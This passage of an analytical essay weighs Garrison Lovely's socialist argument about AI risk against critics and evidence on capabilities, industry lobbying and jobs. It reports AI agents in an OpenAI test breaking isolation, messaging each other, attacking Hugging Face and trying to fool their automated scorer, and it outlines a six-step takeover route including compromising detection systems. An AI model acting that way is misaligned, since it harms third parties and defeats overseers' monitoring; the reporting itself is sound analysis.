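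Robinson, who had once mocked the "hypothetical computer monster", was now largely sympathetic. He told Current Affairs readers that since ChatGPT he better understood why Lovely wrote about AI risk, and that even people who doubt AI's ultimate abilities must concede that it poses enormous risks. His own examples were faked videos, armed robots and home-made viruses. He didn't say that he now expected a machine to take over, so it is less clear that he had changed his mind about extinction than about the subject's importance.

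Lovely also conceded some points to the sceptics. He told Robinson there was "some truth" in the charge that executives talk about extinction to advertise their products or put off regulation. But Altman had said less about extinction as he got closer to power and profit, which is odd if extinction was his best sales pitch. This is only one man's record, though, and Altman may have been addressing different audiences at different times. On Clearer Thinking, Lovely granted part of the complaint that x-risk uses up attention. Anyone who accepts even a 1 percent chance that AI will end the world within fifty years has a strong reason to put that risk ahead of every other problem with AI, and he thought AI safety people did this in practice.

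Lovely conceded less on regulatory capture. Training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, so he doubted that the cost of testing such a model would be what kept small start-ups out. He acknowledged the opposing argument that computing gets cheaper, so a rule about capable models would eventually apply to much smaller developers.

Greenberg then asked for an example of a government that had kept up with a new technology. Lovely had expected the question but admitted he didn't have a great answer. He suggested nuclear power and aviation, which American regulators have made very safe. Greenberg replied that many people think regulators made nuclear power safe by making it too expensive to build. That is a serious complaint about nuclear regulation, since society needs the electricity, but someone who wanted nobody to build AGI, as Lovely later did, might welcome regulation that made AGI too expensive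 to build.

In the interviews, Lovely also discussed some of the socialist ideas that the essay left out. He told Clearer Thinking that he favours worker cooperatives, seats for workers on company boards and state ownership of natural monopolies. He would introduce them all gradually, because he thinks societies have more ways to go wrong than right. For AI, he suggested an international research body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and funded jointly by governments, which would give researchers an alternative to working for a company. He acknowledged that gathering the best people in one place with tens of billions of dollars might bring AGI sooner.

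### Did the left change its mind?

Published left-wing rebuttals of the essay are hard to find. The many sceptical articles of 2026 respond to Jacob Coxon, the AI companies or the idea of x-risk in general, rather than to Lovely. The lack of rebuttals seems more likely to reflect indifference than agreement, at least for the first two years.

Transformer's early 2026 article on the left presents evidence of indifference. It quotes Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote that the left had "completely abdicated" its role in discussing humanity's long-range future. Achiam has an obvious interest in people taking his employer's technology seriously, but the article has plenty of other evidence. The magazine n+1 predicted in autumn 2025 that AI's improvement would stall, but within weeks Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had each released a much better model.

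The article compares left-wing dismissals of AI to conservative dismissals of climate change. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere, which sounds too little to matter unless one knows how its molecules absorb heat. Similarly, knowing that language models predict the next word isn't enough to determine what they can do. The article also offers an explanation for the left's views other than stupidity. Researchers who expected rapid progress moved to companies, which had the computing power, and those who stayed in universities were more sceptical on average. Leftists tend to trust academics over companies, so they heard mainly from the sceptics. Academic publishing is also slow, so a peer-reviewed paper may describe systems a generation or two out of date.

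The exceptions were mostly politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders had begun to warn about AI and wrote that it was getting "far too little discussion in Congress". A strategist for Zohran Mamdani, New York's socialist mayor, said that every candidate should embrace "an aggressive vision" on regulating AI. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator then running for Congress on the issue, attributed the difference to contact with the public, since constituents came to him worried about what AI could do. The article also lists two writers as exceptions, Matt Bruenig, who founded the left-wing People's Policy Project, and the British journalist Aaron Bastani, who imagined machines ending scarcity in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019).

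Two readers objected in the comments. One said the article quotes several sober left-wing criticisms of AI and then accuses the critics of plugging their ears. The other, a historian, said scholars in the humanities care less about whether chatbots work than about what they do to education, where students now get the calculator before they have learned to add. The historian's point is a fair counterexample, because a professor who thinks chatbots have killed the college essay doesn't think they are useless. The article is also mainly about whether AI is powerful, so someone could accept everything in it and still think extinction is very unlikely.

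By September 2026 the mood had changed. The technology journalist Casey Newton noted in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) that the mainstream had long dismissed existential risk as fantasy, and that Coxon's resignation post had reached 159 million views. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) mentions legislative efforts to pause AI development until federal oversight is in place. A few days later The Nation, one of the magazines that Transformer had criticised, published David Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), which tells readers to be afraid and to "regulate aggressively". Futrelle compared that summer's reports of AI agents breaking out of tests to cockroach sightings, because anyone who sees one cockroach probably has an infestation.

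Part of the left had moved closer to Lovely's position, though Merchant and Ball still rejected the extinction story that month. Lovely's essay probably deserves little of the credit, because Futrelle argued from recent incidents, which had frightened many people who never read Jacobin. The Nation was also not neutral, since its book imprint had just co-published Lovely's new book.

### The Obsoleting Project

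Lovely spent nearly three years on his book *Obsolete* and drew on hundreds of conversations with researchers, advocates and people in the industry. OR Books and The Nation planned a general release for June 2026, but it came out in September. In his newsletter announcement, *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder* (2026), Lovely said he especially wanted to reach sceptics and leftists.

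In the book, Lovely mainly changes how he describes what the companies are building. The term "artificial general intelligence" makes people imagine a new kind of mind and argue about whether it could really think. Lovely prefers to describe it as a new kind of machine, "one that doesn't make products or services, but produces labor itself". Tractors and looms let owners replace some workers with capital, but owners always needed people for the rest of the work. The new machine would remove that limit. Lovely calls the attempt to build it the Obsoleting Project, and describes it as "an inequality engine" that turns capital into other people's unemployment. He adds that the companies built it out of humanity's collective work, which they took without asking.

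He had already told Robinson in 2024 that the companies were explicitly trying to make humanity obsolete. Making this claim central has an advantage with left-wing sceptics, because they can believe in the attempt without believing that it will succeed, and Emily Bender's argument about meaning hardly affects it. The evidence for the attempt is good, since OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". That definition doesn't cover all work, however, and a company can pursue a goal for decades without reaching it. The worst consequences that Lovely describes still depend on the technology working.

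Lovely now sorts the debate into "worriers", "accelerationists" and "critics", roughly the safety, booster and ethics camps of the essay, and adds a fourth position, the AI reformer. Reformers think the technology is remarkable but that the wrong people are building it for the wrong reasons. They blame competition, concentrated power and a lack of accountability for both present harms and possible catastrophes. In 2024 he had mainly said that the ethics and safety camps had a common opponent. Saying that the harms have common causes is a stronger claim, and it fits some harms better than others. It can explain why a company releases a chatbot before finding out whether it is safe for teenagers, but not why a government that fears its neighbour builds autonomous weapons, unless "competition" is defined to include nearly everything.

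Lovely also thinks AI safety researchers define their own problem too narrowly. He describes an "Alignment Polycrisis" with four layers:

1. Technical: getting machines to do what people want.
2. Normative: wanting the right things in the first place.
3. Economic: unregulated companies will do only as much alignment work as helps them compete.
4. Geopolitical: fear of foreign rivals, which people often invoke cynically, creates the race it warns about.

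The economic argument is the most useful addition. A company will fix a chatbot that insults customers because it is bad for business, but a flaw that becomes dangerous only in some future system costs the company nothing this year. Lovely had discussed this with Greenberg, along with the economist Robin Hanson's opposing point that a profit-seeking company doesn't want a fully independent model, because such a model might choose its own priorities. Competition may therefore produce more caution about autonomy than Lovely expects, at least where the risk to the company is obvious.

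Lovely concludes that solving alignment is "neither necessary nor sufficient". It isn't sufficient because, as in the essay, an obedient machine would still serve its owner. It isn't necessary because people could decide not to build the machine. But if the race continues, technical alignment becomes necessary, and someone will need to have worked on it beforehand.

### From slowing down to stopping

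Lovely's message changed from "slow down" in the essay to "stop" in the book. He explains, with some embarrassment, that he had long thought stopping was the only adequate answer, but had looked for milder proposals, such as building a "pause button", so that important people wouldn't think him naive. He came to feel that in trying to be taken seriously he "wasn't actually being serious".

In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, Lovely wrote an essay for TIME and republished the opening in *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*. He argued that nobody should pursue "universal labor-replacing machines" any further without strong public support and a scientific consensus that they are safe, though he does not want to stop AI as a whole. He called the attempt to build such machines "democratically illegitimate", regardless of how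 risky it was, because they would affect the entire species irreversibly.

This reverses the burden of proof. Lovely argued in 2024 that the world couldn't wait for scientists to agree that AI was dangerous, whereas this proposal would make companies wait until scientists agreed that it was safe. The democratic argument is probably the better of the two, because it doesn't depend on the probability of extinction. But it would be hard to apply, because companies don't build a labour-replacing machine separately from their other products. They improve general-purpose models, each of which can do somewhat more of people's work than the last, and a regulator would have to decide which improvement went too far.

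Lovely's model for stopping is the Nuclear Freeze, an American mass movement of the early 1980s that called on the United States and the Soviet Union to halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. He credits it with getting President Reagan to reverse himself on arms control, and says researching this history helped convince him that stopping was "eminently achievable". Robinson had pushed him towards the comparison in 2024, when Lovely described an agreement between America and China as "utopian in some sense". Robinson disagreed, because the superpowers had signed arms control treaties at the height of the Cold War.

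Lovely's answer to Robinson is still a good objection to his own book. By the end of the Cold War, he said, both sides widely believed that nobody could win a nuclear war. But many people in Washington and the AI industry think somebody can win the race to AGI, and that the winner will dominate everyone else. The history is also less encouraging than it first looks. Reagan signed a treaty in 1987 that abolished a class of missiles, but the superpowers never adopted the freeze, and Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival as Soviet leader in 1985 surely had a lot to do with the treaty. The movement is decent evidence that public pressure can change a hostile president's policy, but weaker evidence that it can stop a technology that companies expect to make them rich.

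### Reviews from the left and right

Christopher Webb reviewed the book favourably in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026). He begins with a friend, a software engineer, who dreads hearing colleagues ask "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" The friend minds that his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority, not that Anthropic's model solves the problem. Webb thinks Lovely takes apart the arguments of the existing camps "very successfully in most cases", and accepts that the companies have been candid about wanting to do without human labour. He notes that Lovely treats obsolescence as a matter of political economy, whereas Sarah O'Connor's *We Are Not Machines* starts from workers' experience. Webb offers this more as a description than a complaint, but a socialist reader might find that experience lacking in Lovely's book.

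On the book's website, Lovely quotes Publishers Weekly, which called the book "a disquieting debut". He also quotes Marina Bolotnikova, who interviewed him for Vox and wrote that he "transcends the warring tribes" of the AI debate. Bores calls the book "a masterpiece". Authors and publishers choose such extracts to sell books, so readers can't rely on them to learn whether anyone had reservations.

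The most surprising admirer is Gregory Conti, a Princeton political scientist, senior fellow at the conservative Manhattan Institute and editor at large of Compact. He recommended the "exhaustively researched" book to sceptics because it documents the companies' goal of "discarding human labor of all kinds". In the same week, Conti published articles about AI titled "Big Tech's War on Human Achievement" and "The End of Vocation". He evidently shares Lovely's worry about what happens to people when nobody needs their work, a worry that a conservative can hold without objecting to capitalism.

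## Where Lovely and the sceptics part, and what the evidence shows

When Lovely wrote his essay, the main disagreement was over whether AI companies would succeed at what they were trying to do. A socialist and a conservative can both dislike the companies' aims and still disagree about this. The evidence on this question has since changed more than the evidence on any other point in dispute.

### Capability and autonomy

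Oren Etzioni, Melanie Mitchell and Sarah Myers West saw no convincing sign of growing autonomy in 2023. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, now has a common measure of autonomy. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. *Automating AI Research* (2026), published in Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, reports that the best models managed tasks of about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026. The length doubled more than ten times in about four years. But the models still fail half the time on tasks of these lengths, so they need a lot of supervision.

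Models have also done things that are hard to call parroting. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published a version of the proof that a computer can check. The theorem is true even if, as Emily Bender could still argue, the models attach no meaning to the symbols. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a proof is either right or wrong, unlike most work.

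Lovely's feedback loop requires AI to do the research that improves AI. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for this, and published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate, from an index of benchmark scores, as 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

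METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If that is right, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have been going about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Even Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected less, predicting a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, thinks this is significant despite the report's limits. The finding would count against Phil Trammell's argument that large numbers of AI researchers may just duplicate each other's work. But outsiders can't assess it, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the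 evidence METR had found most informative.

AI can speed up a laboratory without being able to run one. METR itself reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions, entirely on its own, to the most important parts of training a model. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a more direct test by Epoch AI. Models had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. In the human technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The test covered only one technique, so the 15 percent is a rough guide.

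AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes similar failures. Its two agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course. They also ignored explicit limits on the length of their papers, which suggests incompetence but isn't reassuring.

#### The attack on Hugging Face

The most striking evidence about autonomy comes from an accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about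 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not find out for a week. It even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

This illustrates a system treating people as obstacles better than Lovely's "playing dead" story does. The agents were trying to pass the test, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the automatic scorer. They were not acting out of malice towards Hugging Face, just as Hawking's dam builder has nothing against ants.

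The attack also complicates Lovely's argument that owners would refuse to unplug a valuable system. Nobody at OpenAI knew that week that there was a choice to make between safety and money.

One of the investigators was Ajeya Cotra, whom Lovely had quoted in the essay and who now works at METR. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She has a particular route in mind, with roughly six steps:

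1. Agents set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company.
2. They compromise the systems meant to detect it.
3. They recruit newer and more capable models.
4. The company hands over more and more of its work to them.
5. Governments and armies come to depend on the same systems.
6. The agents seize power.

If each step had an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole route would have a 26 percent chance. At 50 percent each, the chance would be less than 2 percent. There may be other routes, so neither number is an estimate of the total risk, but takeover can still be unlikely even after a frightening first step. Cotra also says that the agents were not trying very hard to hide from humans or to plan for the long term.

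One of her readers asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on computers with no internet connection. Merchant could reasonably ask the same, since he blames such incidents on the people in charge, but Lovely already assumes that the owners are careless. Another reader wondered whether "rogue agency" was the right description for a system that was just trying very hard to complete its task, though Lovely has always feared something close to that.

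Etzioni, Mitchell and Myers West may have been right about the systems of 2023, but their answer no longer works. Extinction is a separate question. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, though it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Some of the remaining questions can be tested. Epoch AI could repeat its experiment with more techniques. Cotra predicted in August that the best agents would probably be capable of her first step within six months, but no experiment could safely test the last step.

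### Does talk of extinction serve the industry?

Lovely answers the charge of "doom marketing" partly by pointing to who signed the extinction statement of May 2023. Most of the nearly 700 signatories were academics. The only one who ran a publicly traded company was Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of AI safety. Nobody from Amazon, Apple, IBM or the leading makers of AI hardware signed, and no Meta executive did. Lovely asks why the heads of the technology giants didn't sign if they wanted to spread the story.

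Lovely's list of absentees leaves out Google and Microsoft. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and his cofounder Shane Legg signed the statement, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Lovely does say that the heads of the top AI labs signed, and the chief executives of Google and Microsoft did not. Still, the companies closest to the most advanced models were well represented. One would expect that if the people who knew the technology best were worried, but also if the people with the most to sell were advertising, so the signatures can't settle the matter.

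Altman's record is more useful. In January 2023 he described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In May, answering a similar question from senators under oath, he didn't mention extinction. By November he was saying "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and he told an audience that current models, and probably the next couple of generations, didn't need heavy regulation.

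Cotra told Lovely that fear of extinction is "a very anti-industry belief to have", because companies building something that will kill everyone should face very strict laws. The belief does imply that, but an executive can talk about the danger and then oppose such laws, so the evidence should include how companies responded when legislators proposed them.

#### SB 1047 and after

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a plan for preventing catastrophes such as mass-casualty attacks, keep the ability to shut a model down, and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic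 objected to an early version, obtained changes, and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous, an objection similar to Myers West's complaint about Biden's order.

Most of the largest developers fought SB 1047, which would have applied to them and almost no one else. This is evidence against the theory that the companies talk about extinction to obtain rules that crush small rivals. It counts less against a more modest theory, that talk of extinction makes executives look responsible and has no downside for them until somebody writes it into law. Altman and Hassabis both signed the statement, and their companies later opposed the bill.

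The companies' later political spending looks similar. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each asked the Trump administration for federal rules that would override state ones. That August Andreessen's venture capital firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who opposed strict state regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores. Meta set up its own funds. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Andreessen has never claimed to believe that AI could cause extinction. The industry therefore includes several groups with different views, and the group that dismisses the danger has spent more.

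Anthropic hasn't always presented its alarming results as dramatically as it could have, either. In August 2026 it told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the report, it conceded that the speed-up could plausibly exceed two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below two, so the public statement wasn't false. But a company that used danger purely as advertising would have had good reason to say "about twice as fast".

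Internal documents would be better evidence. Lovely compares AI companies to ExxonMobil, whose scientists had established by 1977 that its products were warming the climate. Outsiders know this because the company's records became public. Similar records from AI companies could show whether executives discuss extinction among themselves as a danger, as a message to investors, or both.

### Does it distract from present harms?

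Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms or praised its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about various dangers. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms, which participants considered much more pressing. Hoes's summary, quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, gives bias, misinformation and job loss as examples of present harms. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

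This is good evidence against a simple version of the claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and extinction takes all of it. But the experiments didn't measure institutions, which were the subject of Myers West's complaint. A survey participant can easily worry about two things at once, while an editor has only one front page, a foundation has one budget, and a legislative committee can hold only so many hearings. The experiments also tested the effect of a few headlines, not of years of coverage.

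Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy, argue that such warnings had not produced lasting public mobilisation. Concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, extinction can hardly have taken up all the public's attention, at least before Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. This is awkward for Lovely too, since he wants a mass movement.

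The evidence on money and staff is thin. Lovely cites a 2022 estimate of about 400 full-time AI safety researchers, while the main AI ethics conference had fewer than 900 attendees in 2023. Jobs and conference attendance aren't comparable, but both numbers are far smaller than the nearly 30,000 researchers at a single AI conference in 2021. He also reports that organisations spent roughly $94 million on AI lobbying in the United States in the first three months of 2023, about two-thirds of what AI safety groups received in all of 2022. American disclosure forms don't divide spending by subject, so the lobbying figure probably includes spending on other issues.

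Large technology companies have made deep cuts to their ethics teams, but there is little sign that they did so to fund work on extinction risk. Google DeepMind's ethics board, which included the existential risk researcher Toby Ord, met only once, in 2015. A Google researcher told Lovely that colleagues "don't talk about long-term risk" in the office.

The critics have a stronger case about individuals. When CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton why he hadn't supported Timnit Gebru after Google forced her out, he said that her concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as machines taking over. Jack Clark wrote in 2022 that some people who work on long-term AI policy "ignore, minimize, or just not consider" immediate harms. These admissions deserve some weight because they come from people on the safety side.

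California offers a small test of whether concern about existential risk distracts legislators from AI's present harms. While they were arguing about SB 1047, they also passed a series of bills about present-day AI. Newsom signed more than a dozen of those bills, including some on deepfakes, in the same month he vetoed SB 1047. One state in one year proves little, and a better test would be to count hearings, laws and grants on present harms before and after May 2023, when extinction became a respectable subject.

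### Is capitalism the cause?

There is now fairly direct evidence that competition weakens safety promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train more powerful models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Its co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Both companies gave competition as a reason, though it was also a respectable excuse for something they may have wanted to do anyway.

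Competition also affects what the public can find out. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding this information might be good for safety as well as for Anthropic. But the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, so outsiders can't tell how much of that power goes to safety.

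However, the pressure to remove safeguards doesn't have to come from shareholders. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. This pressure came from the state, for military reasons, though Lovely can argue that Anthropic was unusual and that another company would have agreed.

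Personal ambition is another possible explanation. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, told Lovely that some founders find a machine that might make them "king-emperor of earth" or kill everybody attractive in itself. Lovely also mentions the unilateralist's curse, in which one person can ruin things for a whole group. If 100 people could each start a dangerous project, and each independently had a 5 percent chance of deciding it was worth the risk, the chance that at least one would go ahead is more than 99 percent, even though on average 95 would refuse. The same reasoning applies to biologists who could publish a dangerous virus. Capitalism matters because few ambitious people could build a frontier model without billions of dollars from investors, who choose to fund the optimists.

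The agents that attacked Hugging Face had learned to score well in ways their makers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI says combating it is "a constant effort". A publicly owned laboratory that trained agents by the same method would have the same problem. It might monitor them better if it had no product to release. But the reports on the attack don't show that commercial pressure caused OpenAI's inadequate monitoring, which could also have been ordinary carelessness.

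Competition probably makes the danger from AI worse, and capitalism drives much of that competition. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that capitalism is the root of the danger. Comparing AI companies with a state laboratory of similar ability would help test that claim, but the leading Chinese developers are companies too.

#### Jobs

Lovely thinks the profits that drive the race will come from replacing workers, so one might look for signs that this has begun. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that white-collar employment in the United States had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The fall came mostly from employers not hiring new workers, rather than from layoffs. They name AI as a possible cause. But the best model of early 2023 could reliably do only tasks that take a person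 a few minutes, if that, so AI can't explain much of the early decline. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom are obvious alternative explanations.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen dealt with part of this problem in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by using payroll records to compare workers within the same companies, which removes the effect of shocks that hit a whole company at once. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to the least exposed. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. This looks more like an effect of AI, though a company short of money might also cut junior programmers before junior care workers.

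A stronger test would track hiring at similar employers, some of which adopted AI agents much earlier than others. If the early adopters hired fewer people and made more money, Lovely would have good evidence that replacing workers pays. If they hired fewer people and the work got worse, the results would fit Doctorow's fear.
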